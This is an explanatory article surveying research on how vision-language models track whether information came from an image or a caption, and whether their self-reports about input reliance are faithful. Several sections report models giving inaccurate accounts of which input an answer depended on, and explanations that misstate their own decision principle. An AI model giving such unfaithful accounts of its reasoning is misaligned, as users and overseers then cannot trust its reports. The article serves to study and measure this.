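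The solution is to make the image and caption disagree. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models pairs such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked them to report what was in either the image or the caption. In April 2026, the same team published a larger study of 11 VLMs on whether a model can keep track of which input a piece of information came from.

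The team took photographs from two public collections and gave each one a caption written for a different photograph. To avoid accidental matches, they kept only pairs whose captions had very little in common according to a language model. People checked 20 of these pairs and found no caption that fitted its picture. The prompt included a question such as "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?", with the image first in some runs and the caption first in others.

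Since the two sources describe different scenes, almost anything in the answer is telltale content. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each answer came from the image, the caption or neither. The team set aside the answers from neither source and calculated selectivity from the rest:

selectivity = share from the requested source − share from the other source.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about captions. Ten answers match neither source, 72 match the caption and 18 match the image. Of the 90 that match a source, 80% came from the caption and 20% from the image, so selectivity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A score of 1 means every answer came from the requested source, 0 means the request made no difference, and −1 means every answer came from the wrong source. The ten answers that match neither source do not lower the score, so the team reports their share separately.

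The judge was fairly reliable for this purpose. It agreed with people on 88 of 100 answers. People traced 87 answers to a single source, and the judge chose the other source for only one of them. In the remaining disagreements, people traced the answer to neither source, but the judge traced it to one, usually the image.

With ordinary prompts, selectivity was high, so the models could generally find the source they were asked about. But the published mistakes include cases where a model attributed the image's content to the caption. Qwen2.5-VL-32B received a caption about a woman cooking and a photograph of a building with a slogan on its front. Asked about the caption, it replied, "the caption says, 'pain is temporary, quitting lasts forever.'" Those words were on the building. Gemma 3 12B, asked about a caption describing two women on stools, wrote that "the caption describes" a sheep-herding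 demonstration, which was its reading of the photograph.

Both answers wrongly name the caption as their source. The models probably copied the word "caption" from the question and took the content from the picture. A model asked "What do you see in the image?" may likewise answer "The image shows" because the question mentions an image, so a stated source that only repeats the question is poor evidence of where the content came from.

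### Removing and swapping the labels

A model could find the requested source by its labels, which the team calls markers, or by its content. In most of these models, special tokens show where an image begins or ends, and the team put the word "Caption:" before each caption. A model could also tell the sources apart by content because the tokens of a photograph are very different from those of a sentence.

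To separate the two, the team removed the markers in some runs and swapped them in others, so that each source carried the other's label. They also varied the word the prompt used for the written source, and the effect of the markers depended heavily on that word.

| Name for the written source | Effect of removing or swapping the markers |
|---|---|
| "Text" | Little change in most of the models tested |
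| "Caption" | Large fall in selectivity |
| "Document" | Large fall in selectivity |

Without markers, the models could still report the image when asked for it. When asked for the caption, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell to near chance, and InternVL3-14B fell below zero because it described the picture more often than it reported the caption.

The words "image" and "text" each name a kind of content. A model can find the image without a label because only one part of the prompt consists of image tokens, and any sentence is text with or without a label. "Caption" and "document" describe the role that a piece of text plays. If the label is removed, nothing in a short sentence identifies it as the caption that the question refers to. The team adds that documents can contain pictures, which makes "document" an even weaker guide to the kind of content.

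Caption reports therefore fell partly because the question was unclear. A person given a photograph, an unlabelled sentence and the question "What is in the caption?" might hesitate too. Qwen2.5-VL-32B once answered such a question by defining the word "caption". InternVL3-14B's negative score may have a similar cause, since asking for a caption can also mean asking for a description of the picture.

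When markers and content pointed to different sources, the models mostly followed the content, but less so when the content was less distinctive. With uploaded files, people usually ask about "the document" or "the report", which gives little indication of which tokens to consult. Whether extracted text arrives with a label such as "Text from page 3" depends on the ingestion stack, so the same model might separate the page image from the text well in a product that adds such labels and badly in one that doesn't.

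### Source information inside the model

The team also trained a linear probe on these models' representations of the two kinds of input. It told image tokens from caption tokens with 99.9% accuracy, averaged over 16 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training, accuracy was 49.1%, so the probe was not simply memorising them. Image tokens also resembled one another far more than they resembled caption tokens. On a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated, the average similarity was 0.33 between image tokens, 0.10 between caption tokens and 0.02 between the two kinds.

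This is not surprising, since image tokens come from a vision encoder and text tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But it means the information needed to say "I received an image" is present and easy to extract. It is harder to tell where a fact in the answer came from, because by then the model has combined information from many tokens. Probes trained to recognise mirage-like answers, for example, did much worse.

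Information from the markers also spreads to other tokens. The researchers ran a model with the markers in place and saved its activations for the image and caption tokens. They then ran it without the markers but inserted the saved activations. Selectivity for captions rose from near chance to about 0.6 in two of the three models, which would not have happened if the marker information had stayed at the marker positions. The caption's own tokens had therefore picked up part of the information that they were a caption.

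Finally, the team tried to make the models confuse the image with the caption. They added one vector, or list of numbers, to the activations for the image and another to those for the caption. They trained both vectors on 4,000 examples, rewarding answers from the wrong source, and tested them on 100 new ones.

| Model | Caption selectivity without markers | With saved activations | Overall selectivity with learned vectors at the markers |
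|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Near 0 | About 0.6 | Close to −1 across many layers |
| Gemma 3 12B | Near 0 | About 0.6 | Below 0 in early layers |
| InternVL3-14B | Below 0 | Higher, but a smaller gain | Far below 0 in early and middle layers |

A score close to −1 means Qwen2.5-VL-32B could still separate the sources almost perfectly but reported the wrong one. For example, when asked about a picture of pizzas, it reported the people at a market described in the caption, and when asked about the caption, it reported pizzas. The vectors worked best in early and middle layers, which suggests that the model largely selects a source before the last layers.

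The intervention also damaged the model's language. One answer reads "people walking the at market", so the vectors were disturbing more than source tracking. Vectors at the first or last token of the prompt also caused many mistakes in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-14B, though usually fewer. The researchers therefore claim to have found the positions where interference works best, rather than one internal signal that means "image". They also did not ask the models whether they noticed anything, as introspection experiments do after injecting an internal state.

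### The same words as characters or as a picture

A photograph and a caption differ in both content and form, but the extracted text of a PDF page and an image of that page may differ only in form. If a model handled the text and the image identically, its answers would not show which one it had received.

To compare text and image inputs fairly, an experimenter has to separate reading the words from using them. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) does this by giving a model a task as text, as an image, or as an image that it must first transcribe. In the strictest version, the model transcribes the image in one call and solves the task in another. The experimenter can then attribute errors in the transcript to reading and errors made despite a correct transcript to reasoning.

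Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found that models almost never had trouble reading clean, printed text. They turned passages into plain black-on-white images and asked three open models to transcribe them. The transcripts scored between 98.4 and 100 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

They then tested whether 13 models used the two forms the same way. For each model, they first found questions that it answered the same way five times without a passage. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer, either as characters or as a picture, and counted how often the model adopted the passage's answer in all three attempts. The table gives these rates for five models, calculated from the differences the paper reports. The two datasets are ConflictQA, where a language model wrote the contradicting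 passages, and NQ-Swap, where the passages are real but the answer, such as a name, has been replaced.

| Model | ConflictQA, characters | ConflictQA, picture | NQ-Swap, characters | NQ-Swap, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 89% | 68% | 73% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 92% | 77% | 57% | 28% |

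Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more than twice as likely to give up its own answer on ConflictQA when the contradicting passage was an image rather than text. LLaVA showed the opposite pattern, and the difference was small for most of the other open models.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 pages of up to 48 invented facts, such as the weight of a device that doesn't exist, and asked for one of them. Each model did equally well with characters and with a clear picture, however many facts there were, and made no errors in either form on the single-fact and 48-fact pages. With a small, blurred picture, accuracy fell to 15% for one fact and 25% for 48, so the test could detect reading problems.

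Li and Shi also had models transcribe ten recordings and page images of ten papers. The transcripts contained 99.9% of the facts that a judge had listed for each source, whereas reviews written directly from the source contained only 65%. This measures facts, not exact wording, and the judge drew up the list from a similar transcript, which helps explain the high score. The result is still consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that models can read far more than they use.

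The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Li and Shi's facts were invented, so the models had no competing answer in memory and only had to find the right line. Lee and colleagues used passages that contradicted the answer the models had in memory, and the form of the passage affected which answer they gave. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was tested in both studies, fits this explanation. It found invented facts equally well in either form, but adopted contradicting passages slightly more often when they were pictures. Li and Shi also found that when Claude had to find six numbers and add them without extended thinking, it was right in 82.5% of trials with characters and 100% with a picture. They suggest that the picture may have prompted Claude to write out the numbers before adding them, but they claim only the direction of the effect. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 was among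 Lee and colleagues' 13 models, so it is also possible that the newer Claude would have treated contradicting passages the same way in either form.

The answer itself is thus weak evidence of which form the model received. In Li and Shi's retrieval test, a correct answer was equally likely with either clear form, a likelihood ratio of 1. In the ConflictQA test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 53 / 21 = 2.5 times as likely to adopt the passage's answer when given a picture. Seeing it adopt that answer would raise the probability of a picture from 50% to 71%, but only for this model and this kind of question.

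Lee and colleagues also gave models two contradicting passages together, one in each form. Several open models tended to follow whichever came second. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B adopted one of the two answers on ConflictQA, it chose the picture's answer 16% of the time if the picture came first and 87% if it came second. Some figures in this part of the study need caution. For example, two published numbers for GPT-4o can't both be right, because together they imply that it followed the passages more than 300% of the time.

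Telling a model to consider both forms did not reliably balance them, and the reported results were similarly unstable when a model was told to use only one. In contrast, selectivity was high for photographs and captions. A model can describe a source by copying from it, but when a question has two competing answers, the model must also resolve the conflict.

The software that prepares the image can matter too. When Lee and colleagues cut up images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the way LLaVA's software does, Qwen's slight preference for pictures on NQ-Swap became a preference for characters slightly stronger than LLaVA's, even though Qwen's weights had not changed. An update to the ingestion software could therefore mislead a user who infers the input's form from a model's known habits.

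### Following a request and naming a source

Neither study asked the models which form they had received, and no known study has done so for the same passage. Some of the prompts also included the answer, so a model could have answered correctly by repeating the prompt. Lee and colleagues begin one prompt by telling the model that it has both textual and visual evidence, and Javadov and colleagues list the supplied inputs in their task description.

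A fair test would ask the same question in every run, such as "Did this passage reach you as characters, as a picture, or both?", and vary only the form of the passage. A simple probe can separate text tokens from image tokens, so a model should have the information to answer. It might still answer "as text" every time, because people commonly call a passage text even when looking at a photograph of it.

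High selectivity doesn't show that a model can identify which input a fact in its answer came from. When a question names the caption, the model only has to find the caption and report its content. To identify the source of a fact already in its answer, the model has to work back from the fact to the input. It also has more possibilities to consider, because the fact may have come from both sources, from training or from a guess. In the tests with mismatched captions, the prompt named the source, and the scenes in the image and caption had almost nothing in common, unlike the page image and text layer of an ordinary PDF.

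Models sometimes distinguish the image from the caption without being asked. When the team asked InternVL3-14B about a caption describing people in a supermarket, it reported the caption correctly and then added that the image showed a display case of pizzas instead. An ordinary caption would have matched the image, leaving no such difference to report. Even a correct remark of this kind shows only where each description came from, not which input the model relied on for an answer. When Javadov and colleagues asked models which input an answer rested on and then withheld inputs, the models' statements often did not match their behaviour.

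## Which input the answer depended on

In September 2026, Javadov and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a test of behavioural faithfulness that checks models' claims about their inputs by removing or restoring those inputs.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an earlier, similar check of models' claims about themselves, using text. A model recommends whether to hire a candidate, then rewrites the résumé in a way it predicts would reverse its recommendation. The experimenter gives the model the new résumé to see whether the recommendation changes. Removing a whole input is simpler, because nobody has to decide which words to change.

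### Four tasks and two prompts

The ETH team tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open VLMs from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 35 billion parameters. Each task supplied two inputs, and the researchers could withhold either, giving 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 settings.

| Task | First input | Second input | Items | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary | Poster | 300 films | Varies by film |
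| Parity of a function | Formula | Graph | 384 | In both inputs |
| Maximum flow | Table of capacities | Drawing of the network | 128 | In both inputs |
| Driving scenes | Three camera views | The other three views | 55 | Usually in one set |

The parity task asks whether a function is even, odd or neither. The flow task asks how much can pass through a network from one point to another, given the capacity of each link. Both come from *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that presents the same problem as text and as a picture. Models of early 2024 did much better with the text, and the gap has not closed. In the ETH study, models were more accurate with text alone than with the picture alone in 19 of 20 comparisons, by a median of 14 points on parity and 32 points on flow.

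Every model did each task under two prompts. Under the plain prompt, it only had to give an answer. Under the assessment prompt, it also had to report on the inputs in the same reply. When the model had both inputs, the assessment prompt included an instruction to credit an input only if the answer would have been different without it, and a note that finding an input irrelevant was a normal result.

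When the researchers withheld an input, the plain prompt did not mention it, except in the driving task, where the prompts always listed the withheld cameras. The questions in the mirage tests still referred to the missing picture.

### Looking back at an answer

In one protocol, the model has both inputs. It answers, then states what it would have answered from each input alone. The researchers also run the model with each input alone and apply a simple rule. An input gets credit if it alone leads to the same answer as both inputs together. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the answers from the two inputs alone and *w* is the answer from both, the credited inputs are

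δ(a, w) = {m ∈ {1, 2} : aₘ = w}.

If the set contains one input, only that input was enough on its own. If it contains both, either was enough. If it is empty, neither was enough alone, and the researchers count the answer as needing both. They apply the rule once to the model's predictions of its own answers and once to its actual answers.

In an invented example, a model names a film's genres. It answers "drama, romance" from the plot alone, "comedy" from the poster alone, and "drama" from both. Neither input alone produces "drama", so the executed attribution is that the answer needed both. But the model reports that the plot alone would have given "drama" and the poster alone "comedy". Its stated attribution is therefore the plot, even though the plot alone did not produce that answer.

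The table compares stated and executed attributions across all ten models. Some figures can be calculated from others in the same column or from published differences.

| Attribution | Films: stated / executed | Parity: stated / executed | Flow: stated / executed | Driving: stated / executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input only | 48.8% / 25.5% | 5.5% / 17.9% | 6.5% / 28.7% | 30.4% / 21.6% |
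| Second input only | 8.3% / 16.9% | 1.8% / 0.9% | 3.1% / 5.8% | 27.2% / 14.3% |
| Both needed | 14.3% / 38.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 2.1% / 10.9% | 1.1% / 4.9% |
| Either enough | 28.6% / 19.6% | 92.6% / 80.9% | 88.3% / 54.6% | 41.3% / 59.3% |

On films, the models described the plot alone as sufficient nearly twice as often as it was, and they seldom described both inputs as necessary. On the flow task, they described either input alone as sufficient in 88.3% of cases, but this was true in only 54.6%. The table and the drawing describe the same network, so either has enough information to solve the problem, but the models were often wrong about what they could solve themselves because they read the table far better. A model could make the same mistake about a PDF that arrives as page images and extracted text, because the two usually contain the same words but the model may not read them equally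 well.

These are totals, so they don't show how often a model was right about a particular answer. The researchers report results for individual answers only for the two smallest Gemma models, whose stated and executed attributions agreed on about 42% of film items and 27% of flow problems. Across the four tasks, a median of 25% of these models' judgments credited an input that was not enough on its own to produce the answer, and 8% failed to credit one that was.

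### Predicting the effect of a missing input

In the second protocol, the model receives one input, gives an answer, and predicts the answer it would give if it also had the other input. It then chooses one of two statements, either that its input is sufficient and the other would not change the answer, or that its input is insufficient and the other would change the answer. The researchers then supply the other input.

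For the invented film, the model answers "drama, romance" from the plot alone, predicts that adding the poster would not change its answer, and labels the plot sufficient. When also given the poster, it answers "drama". Javadov and colleagues call this a silent sufficiency failure because the model acted on incomplete evidence without signalling that anything important was missing.

The next table gives medians over the 20 settings of each task. Precision is the share of the model's insufficiency claims after which the answer changed. Recall is the share of changed answers that followed such a claim.

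| Task | Predicted to change | Changed | Called insufficient | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 77.6% | 13.9% |
| Parity | 0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Flow | 0% | 34.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 100% | 58.6% |

In 78 of the 80 settings, more answers changed than the model had predicted, and in the other two no answer changed at all.

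The gap between 9.6% and 70.1% probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. A model that has not seen the poster may have good reason to predict that its answer will change but be unable to predict the new one. Suppose it assigns a 30% probability to keeping "drama, romance" and a lower probability to each alternative. If it has to name one future answer, its best guess is still "drama, romance", so it predicts no change despite assigning a 70% probability to one.

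The choice between "sufficient" and "insufficient" avoids this problem, because a model can choose "insufficient" without naming a new answer. The models chose "insufficient" for only 11.6% of film inputs, so they did underestimate how much the missing input would matter, even if the named answers are a poor measure of that underestimate.

The 77.6% precision of the model's insufficiency claims is not much higher than the roughly 70% that random claims would have had, since 70.1% of film answers changed anyway. If one typical setting had all the median values, the model would call the input insufficient for 116 of 1,000 items, and 90 of those answers would change. Of the 884 it called sufficient, 611 (69%) would also change, so a reader who already knew the overall rate would learn almost nothing from "sufficient". The likelihood ratio for "insufficient" is only (90 / 701) / (26 / 299), or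 about 1.5.

The same calculation is more favourable for driving scenes, where a claim that the images are sufficient lowers the probability of a changed answer from 29% to about 15%, and a claim that they are insufficient raises it to 100%. But the 100% is based on only about nine claims per setting. Even if all nine are correct, the true precision could be as low as 72%, and in the worst setting precision was 28%.

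Choosing "sufficient" was reasonable for the parity and flow tasks. The statement combines a claim about the problem (the formula settles the answer) with a claim about the model (the graph would not change its answer). The first claim is true whenever the model has either form of the problem, but the second is often false. In one setting, restoring the text changed 82% of a model's answers to flow problems.

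### Camera views with a known source

In the driving task, people had already marked which camera view contained the evidence. The questions come from *Where Does the Answer Come From?* by Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026), who collected 122 questions about 73 traffic scenes, each with six photographs taken at the same moment around a car. They kept only questions for which annotators agreed that one view gave the most direct evidence, plus five that no view could answer. The ETH team calls its version GoldenView, after the name for the annotated view.

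Wang and colleagues asked models to name that view. Claude was right 82.6% of the time, GPT-5.4 77.5% and Gemini 74.1%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 12.6%, about the same as random guessing. The best scores are less impressive because a model could do well by always naming the front camera, which is the annotated one for 38 of the 55 questions (69%) in the ETH study. If the full set has a similar mix, Gemini beat that strategy by only about five points. Wang and colleagues also observed that models chose the front camera too often.

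For each question, Javadov and colleagues divided the six cameras into two sets of three, using a fixed formula that did not use the annotation. All ten models were more accurate with the set that contained the annotated view, by a median of 27.9 points, so the annotation marked evidence that affected their answers.

They then compared two ways of finding that set. Stated attribution uses the model's report, and answer reproduction uses the runs with one set at a time. Across 504 combinations of model and question, stated attribution identified a single set 291 times and was right in 283 of them (97.3%). Answer reproduction identified a single set 175 times and was right in 152 (86.9%). Out of all 504 cases, stated attribution found the annotated set in 56% and answer reproduction in 30%. Stated attribution did better by a statistically clear margin for seven of the ten models, and answer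 reproduction did so for none.

Answer reproduction did worse mainly because the models often gave the same answer with either set. One question asks what visible constraints make moving right more feasible than going straight on. Only one of its four options mentions space on the right, so a model could choose the correct option from the wording alone, even without the annotated view. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 94.5% of the questions correctly with all six cameras, and still answered 85.5% and 90.9% correctly with three.

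The preference for front views may also have raised the accuracy of the models' reports. A model that always credited the set with the front camera would pick the annotated set about 84% of the time, without using any information about how it reached its answer. The 97.3% is higher, but it covers only cases in which the model named one set, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Even a perfect score here would show that a model can locate the relevant evidence, not that its answer depended on it. If the front view shows a lorry blocking the lane, a model can report where the lorry is whether its answer depended on the lorry or on the wording. In the terms used for uploaded files, the driving task shows that models can be good at locating supporting evidence but poor at judging reliance.

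### Asking for a report changes the answer

The stated answers came from the assessment prompt, but many of the executed answers came from the plain prompt. This matters only if a model answers differently under the two prompts. The researchers tested this on the eight open models by changing the prompt and keeping the inputs the same. They also recalculated the effect of restoring an input, using the plain prompt on both sides of the comparison. The table shows the median of each effect.

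| Task | Predicted to change | Changed after restoring an input, same prompt | Changed after switching the prompt, same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 8.8% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Parity | 0% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Flow | 0% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Driving | 0.9% | 26.2% | 19.0% |

The models' predictions remain far too low when the prompt stays the same. More answers changed than the models predicted in 60 of 64 settings with the plain prompt on both sides, and in 63 with the assessment prompt. The retrospective result also holds, and is stronger when the prompts match. With the assessment prompt throughout, the open models needed both inputs for 54.1% of film answers, compared with 41.9% under the plain prompt. The models reported needing both for 14.8%.

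The last column still weakens the conclusion about reliance. On films, asking for a report changed almost as many answers as restoring a missing input, and on the other tasks it changed at least 60% as many. Random variation explains little of this, since only one or two of 41 answers differed when the team reran one condition unchanged. The answers seem sensitive to almost any change in the prompt. If the model said that adding the poster wouldn't change a film's genres and they did change, the model was wrong, but the change may have had little to do with what the poster shows.

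Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. A run that adds the poster of a different film would help. If the wrong poster changed nearly as many answers as the right one, most of the changes would reflect general instability, and only the difference between the two counts would measure reliance on the poster's content.

Asking for a report also lowered the open models' accuracy, by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and by 18.4 points on flow problems with both inputs, where the drop was largest for the smaller models. The team suggests that writing an answer and a report together overloads them. GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on drawn networks instead rose from 39.1% to 62.5%. The assessment prompt puts the final answer after the report, so writing the report may have let the model do more of the flow calculation before answering.

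In a product, a user who asks "Which input did you use?" along with the original question may therefore change the model's answer, and the model's account would then be of the changed answer. Asking afterwards would leave the original answer intact, but the researchers avoided this because nothing would ensure that the report was about that answer, and the model might describe an answer it never gave.

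### Strict matching, wording and thinking

Part of the instability on films comes from the scoring. The researchers counted two lists of genres as the same answer only if they were identical, so adding "romance" to "drama" counted as a change. They repeated the analysis with a measure of overlap, the number of genres two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. "Drama" and "drama, romance" have an overlap of 1/2.

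| Overlap needed to count as the same answer | Predicted to change | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical lists) | 8.8% | 72.1% |
| 0.75 | 6.5% | 62.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 22.1% |

These are medians for the eight open models. The underprediction appears at every threshold, but some details of the retrospective result change. At 0.5, the invented model's claim about the plot becomes correct, and the open models no longer say too often that the answer depended on the plot alone (19.2% stated, 22.9% executed). The share of films that needed both inputs falls to 3.1%. The researchers consider 0.5 too lenient, because a list can double in length and still count as unchanged. Even so, the 38.0% figure depends on counting a small change in a list as a different answer.

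The wording of the prompt strongly affected the predictions. The standard version told models that repeating their answer was "the expected answer" whenever the missing input would add nothing. The team tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Removing this hint raised the median share of film answers predicted to change from 10.3% to 32.0%, compared with 68.8% that did change. Across all four tasks, the models still predicted too little change in 52 of 64 cases, exactly the right amount in 8 and too much in 4. The tendency to predict too little change is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the error depends partly on the wording.

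The main results also come from models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, called thinking. With thinking on, the two smaller Qwen models often looped or ran out of space before answering. One of them completed only 0.6% of its reports on plot summaries. A fair comparison was possible only for the two smallest Gemma models, where thinking barely reduced the median gap between predicted and actual change, from 42.1 to 40.9 points.

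That median doesn't reflect a large improvement on poster-only inputs. When Gemma 4 E2B had only the poster, thinking raised the share of inputs it labeled insufficient from 5.9% to 56.7%, and about 95% of those labels were correct. For the slightly larger E4B, the share rose from 15.2% to 39.3%. Both models still predicted too few changes. Nobody has run this comparison on GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 or the four largest open models, and their reports might improve too.

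The improvement may also have limits. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim et al., 2026) tracked the answers of 18 VLMs through their written reasoning. The models often settled on a final answer in the first few steps and then reinforced it, although those trained to reason corrected themselves more. If a model has settled on an answer, further reasoning may only add arguments for it.

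### What removing a whole input leaves open

Removing an entire poster shows whether the answer depended on the poster, but not whether it depended on the picture, the title or the list of actors. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B achieved 93% of its full score on film genres when given only the film's name, presumably because it knew many of the films from training. A model that reads the title on a poster and remembers the film depends on the poster, but doesn't get the genre from the artwork. The rule also assigns each answer to one of four categories, whereas Shapley values, another attribution method, give each input a share.

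An answer can also depend on an input that makes it worse. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 81.3% of flow problems from the table alone, but only 62.5% when it also had the drawing. The drawing contained no new information, so it seems to have distracted the model. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) reports a milder effect on the same benchmark, where adding a redundant picture to the text improved accuracy little or not at all and sometimes slightly lowered it.

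Zhou, Zhao and colleagues measured such distraction directly in *Moground* (2026). They wrote questions that a model can answer from a picture but not from its caption, such as the colour of a flag in a painting. Seven open VLMs answered first from the picture alone and then with the caption added, and between 3.4% and 13.6% of their correct answers became wrong. The rate always fell when the researchers replaced the caption with another picture's caption, shuffled words or filler of the same length, so the caption's content mattered, not just the added text. The ETH study has no such control.

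Suppose a model calls the flag pink when it has only the picture, white when it has only the caption, and yellow when it has both. Neither input alone produces "yellow", so under the attribution rule the answer needed both. This is true of the model's behaviour, but a reader might conclude that both inputs contained useful evidence, when the caption only misled the model. A model that reported "I used the picture" would fail the test even though it had named the only input with relevant evidence.

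### Explanations that do help predict behaviour

Other research is more encouraging about models' accounts of themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 language models written descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Another model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

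(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped the observer more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests the model's own explanations contained some information the other models lacked.

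Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would hit four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

These findings are compatible with those from ETH Zurich. Mayne and colleagues give credit for any improvement in prediction, so an explanation can score well by identifying one feature that matters, whereas Javadov and colleagues require the model to state the exact answer it would give with a different set of inputs. A model may correctly report that a patient's age influenced its diagnosis and still wrongly predict the diagnosis it would give from half of the patient's file. The tests also differ in their inputs. Mayne and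 colleagues used only text and changed a few details at a time, so their scores can't support claims about pictures or extracted text.

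## Shapley values: comparing an answer with its explanation

The ETH team's rule credits an input only if that input alone reproduces the answer. A Shapley value instead gives each input a share of the credit. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among players who earned it together. Researchers calculate it from the model's outputs under different inputs, without relying on what the model says about itself. They can calculate the shares for an answer and for the model's explanation of that answer, then compare them.

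### Dividing credit between two inputs

Suppose a model answers a question about a page using its text and an image. The table shows the probability *v* that the model gives to its final answer (the numbers are invented).

| Inputs | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 |
| Text | 0.60 |
| Image | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.85 |

The text adds 0.35 if it comes first (0.60 − 0.25) and 0.45 if the model already has the image (0.85 − 0.40). The Shapley value φ is the average over the two orders:

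φ(text) = ½ [v(text) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(image)] = ½ (0.35 + 0.45) = 0.40

φ(image) = ½ [v(image) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(text)] = ½ (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.20

The two values sum to 0.60, the whole gain from having both inputs, so the text gets two-thirds of the credit. Shapley values always sum to the whole gain. Inputs that contribute equally get equal values, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. With more than two inputs, each input's value is the average gain from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

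### Images count for more in explanations

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) calculated such shares for four open VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. They used three tasks with free-form questions about pictures and nine multiple-choice tasks about whether a caption fits a picture, with 100 examples per dataset.

They treated every text token as a separate input and cut each picture into patches, usually 36, so that text and picture had similar numbers of pieces. They then hid random combinations of tokens and patches and recorded how the probability of each output token changed. With 72 pieces there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations, so they sampled only 145, one more than twice the number of pieces. For each output token, they scaled the Shapley values so that their absolute sizes summed to 1, and then averaged over the whole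 output. The text share is the part of the total that belongs to text tokens. Because the sizes are absolute, a patch that made the output less likely also counts.

The table shows the shares for VQA, a set of everyday questions about photographs. The model writes a post-hoc explanation after its answer and a chain of thought before it.

| Model | Answer: text / image | Post-hoc explanation: text / image | Chain of thought: text / image |
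|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% / 13% | 63% / 37% | 61% / 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% / 3% | 69% / 31% | 71% / 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% / 11% | 84% / 16% | 83% / 17% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% / 15% | 83% / 17% | 83% / 17% |

Text received at least 60% of the credit in every task, but the image counted for more in explanations than in answers. Parcalabescu and Frank also report that the image's contribution increased more for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations. On VQA, this holds for only two of the four models.

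An explanation can therefore suggest that the model relied on the picture more than it did when choosing its answer. Suppose someone asks a model what colour the markings on a road are. It might answer "yellow" mainly because road markings are often yellow. To explain that answer, it has to write something about the scene, which requires the picture. If it mentions a digger beside the road, that detail came from the picture, but the model might have answered "yellow" for almost any road.

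The high text shares are harder to interpret, because the text includes the question. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct colour of a car when it has the question and picture, 0.3 with the question alone, and 0 without the question. The text's Shapley value is then ½ (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.6 and the picture's is ½ (0 + 0.6) = 0.3, although only the picture shows the colour. The results therefore don't imply that a model given a PDF would rely on extracted text more than on page images. The balance also varies between models. In Parcalabescu and Frank's earlier *MM-SHAP* (2022), two versions of ALBEF, an older kind of VLM, had average text shares of 56% and 62% on one benchmark.

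Part of the increase in image share for explanations could also come from the method. A word such as "the" may depend mainly on the words before it, so its values for the question and the picture would be mostly sampling noise. This noise spreads evenly over tokens and patches, and the scaling gives "the" as much weight as "yellow". An explanation has many such words, which would pull its image share towards 50% even if the model used the picture no more than before.

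### Self-consistency and faithfulness

An answer and its explanation can have similar overall shares but rely on different words and patches. The CC-SHAP score compares the credit piece by piece, using the cosine similarity between the two lists of values. It is 1 if the answer and the explanation used every piece in the same proportions, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For example, if two words and two patches get credits of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for the answer but 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for the explanation, the score is 0.33.

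On VQA, mPLUG-Owl3 scored 0.43 for post-hoc explanations, although its text share barely changed. The other three models scored between −0.07 and 0.22.

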